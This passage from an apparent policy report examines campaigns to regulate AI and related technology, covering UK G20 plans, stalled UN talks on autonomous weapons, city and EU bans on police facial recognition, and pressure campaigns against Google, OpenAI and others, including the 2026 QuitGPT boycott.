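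On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned of AI systems that could build themselves without human control, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but he announced no bill to regulate AI developers.

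ControlAI's campaign had asked for exactly this use of the G20 presidency in its September letter, and it may have made the G20 an obvious place to take the problem. But a cyberattack that Burnham said AI tools had enabled had just disrupted the department that pays benefits, and he attributed his concern to conversations with insiders over the preceding days. These were the heads of AI companies and the AI Security Institute, which exists because of the attention AI risk received in 2023.

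Britain has therefore moved from attention to the agenda on the outcome ladder twice, in 2023 and 2026, without adopting a formal rule on the most powerful models. Burnham's principles do not include the ban that campaigners wanted, and a compact would be an informal rule unless governments wrote it as a treaty.

Burnham hopes to have it signed at a summit in November 2027, a year after his warning. If the excess attention halves every two months, less than 2 per cent of it would be left by then. But the summit has a date, so officials will have to prepare something for it even if newspapers have stopped covering the issue.

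## Two campaigns with long records, on autonomous weapons and police facial recognition

Campaigns about the most capable AI models are too recent to show much about which rules last, so this section looks at two older ones. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in April 2013 and wants a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets. It has kept the issue in front of governments for 13 years but has not won a treaty. Civil-liberties groups won the first ban on police facial recognition in a big American city in May 2019. About two dozen state and local governments had restricted the technology by the end of 2021, but some soon reversed their decisions.

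### A quick start in Geneva

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know what it will hit, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone isn't autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot makes those decisions. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, including the requirement that armed forces distinguish civilians from combatants. Campaigners want a treaty that goes further, banning autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restricting the rest.

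The campaign against autonomous weapons reached the diplomatic agenda within seven months of its launch. In November 2013, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject, and talks opened in Geneva the following spring. The convention was an obvious place for these talks because it dates from 1980 and already had protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The campaign doesn't deserve all the credit, because a United Nations human rights investigator also called for national moratoriums in spring 2013.

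Publicity continued after that. More than 1,000 AI experts signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and a 2018 Ipsos poll found that 61 per cent of adults across 26 countries opposed them. Governments also kept meeting about the issue, so fading attention is a poor explanation for the lack of a treaty.

### One objection is enough

The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a draft, the chance that nobody objected would be about 28 per cent (0.99 to the power of 128). Real objections aren't independent, because allies confer. But when one country is certain to object, the support of the other 127 isn't enough. Its diplomats can wait while the others weaken the text to avoid ending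 without an agreement.

Stop Killer Robots complained about this rule in *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018), after a meeting that ended just before midnight with an agreement to continue the talks but for fewer days. In 2021 the CCW held a review conference, a larger meeting held about every five years. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States and others stopped the conference from authorising treaty negotiations. Two years later, members asked a group of government experts to work on elements of an "instrument", a word that left open whether the result would be legally binding. The group got ten days of meetings a year until 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

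Governments can also obstruct the talks without arguing about weapons. At earlier meetings, some refused to confirm the rules of procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) suggests this is one reason it was hard to find a country willing to chair the 2026 conference.

Supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but have no legal force. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does.

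| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

These counts come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), the UN General Assembly's official records of its 2024 and 2025 resolutions, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and a report in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

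The number of countries voting yes has barely changed, at about 160, but the resolutions have become more demanding, which is progress of a kind. The first stressed an urgent need to address the problem. Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the 2024 resolution set up informal talks in New York. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations on rules.

Opposition among governments has grown, however. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). By October 2026, the opponents also included the United States and Israel.

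### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The experts adopted their report in September 2026. It describes what an autonomous weapon is and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version leaves out ethics, the design and development of weapons, and whether their behaviour is predictable or explainable. By then 70 CCW members, more than half, supported treaty negotiations.

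The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the week negotiating informally, a former UN nuclear official told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The main proposal shrank as follows, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International:

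1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. During Friday night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still promised to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
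5. By 3.30 a.m. the text said "elaborate" instead, and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a treaty is still possible. But the new process keeps the same veto, and the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a treaty will pass without one.

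Diplomats said Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage. But the United States had proposed in October to spend five years on a non-binding instrument, so it might have refused a binding one even if Russia had given way.

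Governments have bypassed the CCW before, with separate treaties on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a similar ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use if no country that makes them joined. Campaigners reply that a treaty among willing countries can put pressure on the rest. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a German report on the 2021 conference, says this largely worked for landmines.

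### What changed without a treaty

The talks did produce an informal rule. In 2019, CCW members agreed on the principles that international law applies to all weapons and that humans must remain responsible for using them. The 2021 conference reaffirmed these principles, so they are durable by the two-year standard. But a government can follow them without giving up any weapon it wants, which helps explain why nobody has tried to get rid of them.

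The best-known national policy came before the campaign. Since November 2012, a US Defense Department directive has required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch published its first report calling for a ban two days before the directive, too late to have influenced it. The campaign more plausibly influenced a 2018 resolution in which Belgium's parliament asked its government to support a ban. That year, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, after its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.

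In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries endorsed. Campaign pressure may have encouraged it, but the declaration also gave governments an alternative to signing a treaty. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution, also non-binding, that demanded continued human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, the United Nations reported.

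Meanwhile, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. A rule could once have prevented the first use of such weapons, but armies would now have to agree to give them up.

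### Cities ban police facial recognition

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with a database of known faces. The ban changed little for the police, since they had tested the software but weren't using it at the time.

Campaigners had two pieces of evidence from 2018. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems for guessing a person's gender were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with arrest photographs. Neither test reproduced ordinary police work. The first measured gender classification, and Amazon objected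 that the ACLU had accepted matches at a lower confidence level than Amazon recommended to police.

Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland and Berkeley, California, passed bans later in 2019. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The murder drew enormous attention to police power and racial discrimination, though it had nothing to do with facial recognition. Campaigners had ordinances that other councils could copy, and Boston banned the technology within a month. That September Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public. The murder probably made these later bans much easier to pass, but it can't have started the bans, because San Francisco and the other cities had already passed theirs.

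### Three companies pause

The companies responded to the protests even faster. On 8 June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and in 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

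Amazon's promise put its existing police business at risk, while Microsoft said it wasn't selling to American police departments anyway. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI kept selling to police, so the three pauses affected which supplier a department could use more than whether it could get the software.

The wording of the promises allowed the companies to return to selling facial recognition. In 2023 IBM won a contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that included facial matching. Campaigners said this broke IBM's promise, but IBM denied that the system was general-purpose facial recognition. In January 2024 news emerged that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. Amazon had suspended face comparison for police investigations, so whether the project broke its promise depends on which features the FBI used and for what. Congress never passed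 the law that Microsoft was waiting for.

### Crime rises and some bans give way

Murders in the United States rose by almost 30 per cent in 2020. Councils that had voted for bans during the protests soon faced residents worried about crime, and police who said the software would help solve it.

| Rule | Adopted | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, ban on city use | May 2019 | Still in force in 2024, when voters relaxed other limits on police surveillance |
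| California, ban on use with police body cameras | October 2019 | Expired in January 2023 |
| Vermont, ban on police use | October 2020 | Exception for child sexual exploitation cases added in 2021 |
| New Orleans, ban on police use | December 2020 | Partly reversed in July 2022 |
| Virginia, near-total ban for local police | Spring 2021 | Replaced by permission with conditions in July 2022 |

The New Orleans and Virginia bans each lasted less than two years. Virginia's legislature replaced its ban with a different rule, an outcome that Peters and Hogwood called succession. Police there may now use facial recognition for listed purposes, but the software must have scored at least 98 per cent for accuracy in federal tests, and a match alone doesn't justify an arrest. Campaigners lost the ban, but Virginia's police still face more restrictions than they did before 2021.

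California's ban had an expiry date and was not renewed. Its opponents only had to stop supporters from assembling a new majority to extend it, and didn't need a majority of their own to repeal it. A temporary rule can be easier to pass, but campaigners then have to win a majority again when public attention may be much lower.

The New Orleans council voted 4 to 2 to let police use facial recognition in investigations of violent crime. The city's rules limited it to searches for specific suspects, but the Washington Post reported in May 2025 that officers had for about two years received automatic alerts when a private network of more than 200 cameras recognised someone on a watch list. The police chief had suspended the alerts that April.

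Bans that remained in force also failed to stop all use of facial recognition. The Post found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked police in neighbouring places to run searches for them. San Francisco's officers did so at least five times, without getting a match. City bans also don't bind federal agencies. In 2025 American immigration officers began identifying people with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

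A reliable count of the bans still in force is hard to find. Campaigners' lists often mix outright bans with temporary ones and with laws that only require a council's approval. The best-documented reversals are a small share of the roughly two dozen laws, but a ban that police evade by going through a neighbouring department would still be listed as a success.

### Europe bans it with exceptions

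European campaigners could focus on a single large law. In late 2020 a coalition of digital-rights groups launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance, which uses faces and other bodily features to track people in public. Their official EU petition fell far short of the million signatures it needed. The groups had more success with institutions. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on automatically recognising people in public places, and that October the European Parliament voted 377 to 248 for a resolution against police use of this technology.

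Parliament put a full ban on live facial recognition in public into its version of the AI Act in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. The failed petition evidently didn't prevent this. But national governments, which run the police, had to approve the Act too, and they wanted exceptions. After the final negotiations that December, the ban covered only police use of live recognition in public, and allowed it for three purposes:

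- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must first pass its own law allowing such use. Police then need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours. The Act doesn't ban searching recorded footage but places it under the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed. The Act also exempts national security.

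Campaigners did win some bans with fewer loopholes. The Act forbids companies and governments from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview AI did. It also forbids emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. These bans took effect on 2 February 2025, so they have reached the fourth step of the outcome ladder but are too recent to count as durable.

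Weeks later, in March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police identify participants with facial recognition. Campaigners argued that this broke the AI Act. Part of the dispute was whether police would use live recognition, which the Act bans with exceptions, or search recorded images, which it doesn't ban.

### Why cities could act when Geneva could not

San Francisco's ban needed the approval of one board of 11 supervisors, and the eight votes it got were enough to override a mayor's veto. The EU needed Parliament and the national governments to agree, and the result was a ban with exceptions. The weapons talks needed agreement from 128 governments and produced no ban. These cases fit the idea that the number of parties able to block a ban decides the result, though three cases can't prove it. The drawback for campaigners is that a single council can also repeal a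 rule it has passed, as happened in New Orleans.

The campaigns against police facial recognition also benefited from local decision-making. City councillors were restricting their own employees, and residents could question the councillors at meetings. Giving up facial recognition doesn't make a city weaker than its neighbours, whereas a country may fear that giving up autonomous weapons would leave it weaker than others. The officials deciding about those weapons in Geneva also represent governments that buy and use weapons.

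Outsiders can sometimes check what the police are doing, since searches leave records that reporters and defence lawyers can demand, but evidence of the workarounds still took years to come out. Compliance with a weapons treaty would be even harder to check. The same drone might attack with or without human approval, depending on its software, and Anews notes that public information doesn't always reveal how much control a person had.

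War has had a less simple effect on the weapons talks than crime had on the bans. Fighting has made the danger more visible, but it has also given armies a reason to keep the weapons. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones, abstained in 2024, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. Yet according to the Guardian's coverage, as relayed by Antena 3, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol in November 2026 or were open to one, while Britain, France and Germany were among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

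Countries can abandon a weapons ban when the threat of war grows. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all given up anti-personnel mines under the landmine treaty. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all five announced that they were leaving it.

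## What campaigns against AI developers obtained and what the companies kept

Some campaigners appeal to AI companies instead of governments. A chief executive can agree to a demand quickly, without a treaty or a council vote, and few laws yet cover the changes these campaigners want.

### How publicity can hurt a company

Bad publicity worries a company when its readers can act on it. Customers can switch to a competitor. Staff can leave, and a company that builds advanced AI can't easily replace its best researchers while rivals are hiring. Investors may notice both, especially when the company is about to go public. Executives may also fear that a scandal will lead to a stricter law than the campaigners asked for.

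AI companies have far more customers than staff, but customers are harder to organise. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, thinks a small number of cancellations rarely sways a company but a large enough number can, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Staff have more influence per head than customers, because a dozen engineers can delay a project by resigning.

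Companies sometimes back down quickly. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples. Google adjusted its AI search summaries after one included advice to put glue on pizza. Apple apologised and changed its policy after the Guardian reported that contractors were listening to recordings from Siri, its voice assistant. OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it after a Vox investigation revealed them. Each company could fix the problem cheaply and without changing its main business, but most AI campaigns ask for something more expensive.

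### A model with the press as the only regulator

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also built a mathematical model to find out when press coverage alone could make developers behave safely. The model pairs developers with users. Each developer offers either a safe product, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one. The user can consult a news outlet before deciding whether to adopt the product. Careful outlets investigate developers and charge for their reports, while careless outlets are free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

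The payoffs depend on six quantities:

- G, what a user gains from a safe product;
- L, what a user loses from an unsafe one, which is more than G;
- D, what a developer gains when someone adopts its product;
- K, the extra cost of making the product safe;
- R, the price of careful reporting;
- q, the chance that a careful outlet judges a developer correctly.

| User's strategy | User's payoff if product is safe | User's payoff if unsafe | Developer's payoff if safe | Developer's payoff if unsafe |
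|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −K | 0 |
| Always adopt | G | −L | D − K | D |
| Follow a careless outlet | 0.5G | −0.5L | 0.5D − K | 0.5D |
| Follow a careful outlet | qG − R | −(1 − q)L − R | qD − K | (1 − q)D |

Users and developers gradually copy whichever strategy is paying better in their own population. For a developer, the comparison between safe and unsafe comes down to one inequality. Safety pays only if

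(2q − 1) × D × x > K

where x is the share of users who follow careful outlets. Everyone else treats safe and unsafe developers alike, so only these users reward safety. A user who has sworn off AI for good gives developers no reason to improve, because nothing they do will win that user back. A boycott therefore needs to tell the company what would end it.

Suppose careful outlets are right 90 per cent of the time, a developer gains 0.4 from each adoption and safety costs it 0.1. About 31 per cent of users must then follow careful outlets before the developer profits from safety. If safety costs 0.2, the share rises to about 63 per cent. If the outlets are right only 60 per cent of the time, safety is unprofitable at either cost, even if every user follows them.

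With G at 0.4, L at 0.8 and R at 0.05, users do best by paying for careful outlets when between about 30 and 88 per cent of developers are safe. Below that range they do better by avoiding AI, and above it by trusting every developer. This produces a cycle in which careful readers make safety profitable, so most developers become safe. Users then stop paying for information they no longer seem to need, some developers become unsafe, and careful reporting becomes valuable again.

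The cycle doesn't always start. In one run with the cost of safety set at 0.2, a population that began with half its developers safe entered the cycle, while one that began with 45 per cent safe collapsed until every developer was unsafe and every user refused AI. The researchers also tried more than a million starting points under slightly different assumptions, and 38.6 per cent ended in the same collapse. Simulations with smaller populations, in which people occasionally try a new strategy at random, escaped it.

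In the model, harm falls on the person using the product. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out harms to society, such as copyright violations and biased decisions. This limit is serious here because most campaigns against AI developers concern people other than the customer. Someone who fears extinction from AI is no safer after switching chatbots. The model also gives each user a single news source and leaves out bias in the press. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, helped fund the work with a small workshop grant.

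### Google's staff and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google had a contract to help. In April 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the company's involvement. They also wanted a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology" (The Quint, *Google Won't Use AI to Make Military Weapons, Says Sundar Pichai*). A dozen employees resigned according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), or dozens according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

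Google responded to the campaign within about two months. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, according to ITPro's *Google publishes ethical code for AI following Project Maven fallout*. Days later, Pichai published AI principles. They ruled out weapons and anything else designed mainly to hurt people, Data Center Dynamics reports. They also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms.

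The petition by Google employees was close to internal lobbying, since they were addressing their own management, but the press covered it widely and the resignations made it harder to ignore. Google had wanted the contract and gave it up after staff objected, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a campaign changing an AI company's decision.

However, Google promised less than the campaign demanded. It could still work for the armed forces on anything whose main purpose wasn't to injure people. The campaign also didn't end Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors such as Palantir.

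On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance. The new principles instead promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the 2018 principles needed updating. They argued in a post that democracies should lead in AI development, Fortune (2025) reports. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced a clear commitment with vague language that could permit weapons and surveillance.

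The pledge lasted almost seven years, so it counts as durable by the two-year standard, but it ended when the conditions that produced it changed. In 2018 military work was a small part of Google's business, and its employees could embarrass it. By 2025 its rivals were competing for defence contracts, and Google had become less tolerant of protest at work. In April 2024 it fired dozens of employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In December 2025 the Pentagon put Google's Gemini on a new AI platform for its staff.

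### OpenAI's charity and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and from 2019 it ran its business through a subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a public mission against its shareholders' returns. The non-profit would have received shares and lost control.

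Opponents could take their complaint to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both have a legal duty to protect charitable assets, such as those OpenAI's non-profit held. Dozens of California non-profits and foundations formed a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI and pressed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act. In April 2025 a separate group that included former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton published a letter, "Not For Private Gain", asking both attorneys general to keep the non-profit in charge.

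On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, after agreeing to conditions with Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings. The main ones were:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
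- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider the company's mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The non-profit's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

Campaigners did not get everything they wanted. The old structure capped what investors could earn and gave any excess to the non-profit. The new one removed the cap and gave the foundation about a quarter of the shares. When it took effect, almost the same people sat on both boards, so a safety committee that wanted to stop a release would have had to confront close colleagues.

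The coalition was not the plan's only opponent. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over it, and Meta had asked Bonta to block it. The attorneys general would have had to review the plan in any case, and the campaign probably gave them arguments and some political cover. Campaigning also exposed organisers to legal demands. As part of the Musk litigation, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, demanding information about their funding and communications.

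The conditions can't reach the two-year mark until October 2027. But they are already harder to undo than Google's principles were, because OpenAI can't drop them on its own and the attorneys general can take the company to court.

### PauseAI asks Google for a safety report

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their most advanced models, including what part governments play in testing. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limitations. It published a short one about three weeks later and more detail after that. Google had labelled the first release experimental, so the dispute was partly about when a model counts as released.

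PauseAI made this its main British campaign that year. On 30 June, its protesters staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London office. Only a few dozen people attended, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. In late August, 60 members of the British Parliament signed an open letter from PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The letter made two modest requests: a deadline for publishing safety evaluations and a definition of deployment that includes experimental releases.

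Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and it did not accept the deadline. It did, however, publish a model card and a safety report when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November. PauseAI could reasonably see that as progress, but by then Google had also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California had passed SB 53, which requires large developers, from January 2026, to publish a report with each new frontier model. Both the protest and the new laws, which carry penalties, pushed Google toward publishing such reports.

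The campaign's most useful achievement may have been the parliamentarians' letter. A few dozen protesters are easy to ignore, but PauseAI got 60 legislators to complain as well by focusing on a promise Google had already made and anyone could check.

### Two hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with Stop AI, fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI, but it didn't stop.

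Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet protested outside Google DeepMind in London for two and a half weeks, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. They asked Google to promise to stop releasing models if every other company agreed to do the same. They ended the protest for health reasons before Google had agreed to anything.

Trazzi still considers the hunger strike a success because of the press coverage and an answer Hassabis gave at Davos four months later. A journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies took part, and he said, "I think so." That is close to what the protesters requested, but he was saying what he would advocate, not committing Google to a pause. He also risked nothing by saying it, since nobody expected every other company to agree. We can only guess whether the hunger strike influenced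 him, but it may at least have made the question more obvious to ask.

Asking each company to promise to pause if the others do makes some sense, because it removes the objection that a company which stops alone falls behind its rivals. If every leading company made this promise publicly, campaigners could turn to how to verify a pause. But each company can safely agree as long as it expects another to refuse.

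### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

QuitGPT began in late January 2026 as a boycott over political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. The organisers, dozens of left-leaning Americans in their teens and twenties, also objected to a ChatGPT-powered tool that the US immigration service used to screen résumés. By mid-February they had reported 17,000 sign-ups, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

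The boycott grew after OpenAI took a Pentagon contract on 27 February. The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had broken down after Anthropic refused to let it use its models without guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Within about a week QuitGPT was claiming 2.5 million participants, but that figure included people who had only shared news of the boycott, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). In *Raving Against the Machine*, a later interview published by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information, the organisers raised the figure to 4.5 million and estimated that they had directly caused about 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. Psst.org didn't verify either number. The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI had no publicly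 traded shares, so no market price could confirm this.

Independent data show a sharp rise in ChatGPT uninstalls in the first days. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives figures from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps. American uninstalls on 28 February were almost four times the previous day's, an increase of almost 300 per cent. From then until 3 March, they averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. The organisers claimed an increase of almost 600 per cent, about twice Sensor Tower's figure for the first day.

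The number of uninstalls is a poor measure of how many users remain. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent that Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday, but people may use it less at weekends, and daily users were down only 2 per cent from the previous week. Worldwide, daily users rose 3 per cent on the Monday. Some people who deleted the app may also have kept using the website, although American visits to it on Sunday were 17 per cent lower than a week earlier.

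The longer record comes from Statcounter, which measures how often people click from a chatbot to another website. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) gives these shares of all such clicks:

| Chatbot | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.5% | 80.0% | 78.2% | 76.9% |
| Google Gemini | 7.2% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude, from Anthropic | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

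Claude's share doubled in March, peaked at 3.6 per cent in the middle of the month and then slipped. In April it still held about two-thirds of what it had gained between January and the peak. Many people who switched because of the news evidently stayed, so the effect on customers lasted longer than attention to a news story usually does.

But the boycott can't explain most of ChatGPT's losses. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), which tracks app use, found that ChatGPT had 38.7 per cent of daily users among the seven leading apps in March, down from almost 52 per cent six months earlier. By then its share had fallen for four months in a row, and the first fall came before QuitGPT existed. It fell again in April, when Claude's share was also falling and Gemini's was rising.

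ChatGPT was not shrinking overall, either. Its app passed a billion monthly users in May, according to Sensor Tower estimates in Reuters' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026). Americans who installed Claude in the first quarter spent only 5 per cent less time on ChatGPT a month later, which indicates that many had added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. OpenAI's own *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also describes growth across age groups in the quarter of the boycott.

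### What changed in the contract

OpenAI quickly changed its agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new terms on 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had approached a Pentagon official to rework the deal after the backlash, and that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. Altman told employees that the original announcement "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

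The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This left the government room to buy location records or browsing histories from data brokers and analyse them. The new version states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons" and explicitly covers personal data bought commercially. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement before using its services.

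The Decoder credits both users who left and OpenAI employees who publicly questioned the deal with the change. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered, TechRadar reports. QuitGPT's rally at OpenAI's headquarters took place on 3 March, a day after the announcement, so it can't have caused the change. The weekend's uninstalls could have, but nobody outside the company knows how much weight Altman gave them compared with his own staff's objections.

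The Pentagon may also have thought it was conceding nothing. One of its officials told Axios that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Critics noticed that the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and that it applies "consistent with applicable laws". Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that American governments have previously stretched the idea of what is technically legal to cover mass surveillance. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's muddled statements that week raised further doubts about how far it would go for the government.

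Unlike Google's principles, the contract legally binds its two parties. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms. But customers and campaigners have no such right, and they would struggle to learn of a breach because the work is classified. The promise therefore depends on OpenAI's willingness to give up a contract it was eager to get.

QuitGPT also asked OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and to refuse to let AI power lethal autonomous weapons. The March changes did not address donations. The contract forbids the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that its models couldn't do so anyway because they run in the cloud and not on the weapon. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*,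 found the boycott still active in June, when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Marches to the companies' doors

On 28 February 2026, the day uninstalls of ChatGPT surged, PauseAI and a new group called Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer reports that about 300 people were there at the march's peak, and that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. It was Britain's biggest AI protest so far. PauseAI wanted a pause, while Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how the country develops AI. The protesters Transformer's reporter asked about the Pentagon dispute hadn't been following it, so the march and the boycott seem to have drawn different people.

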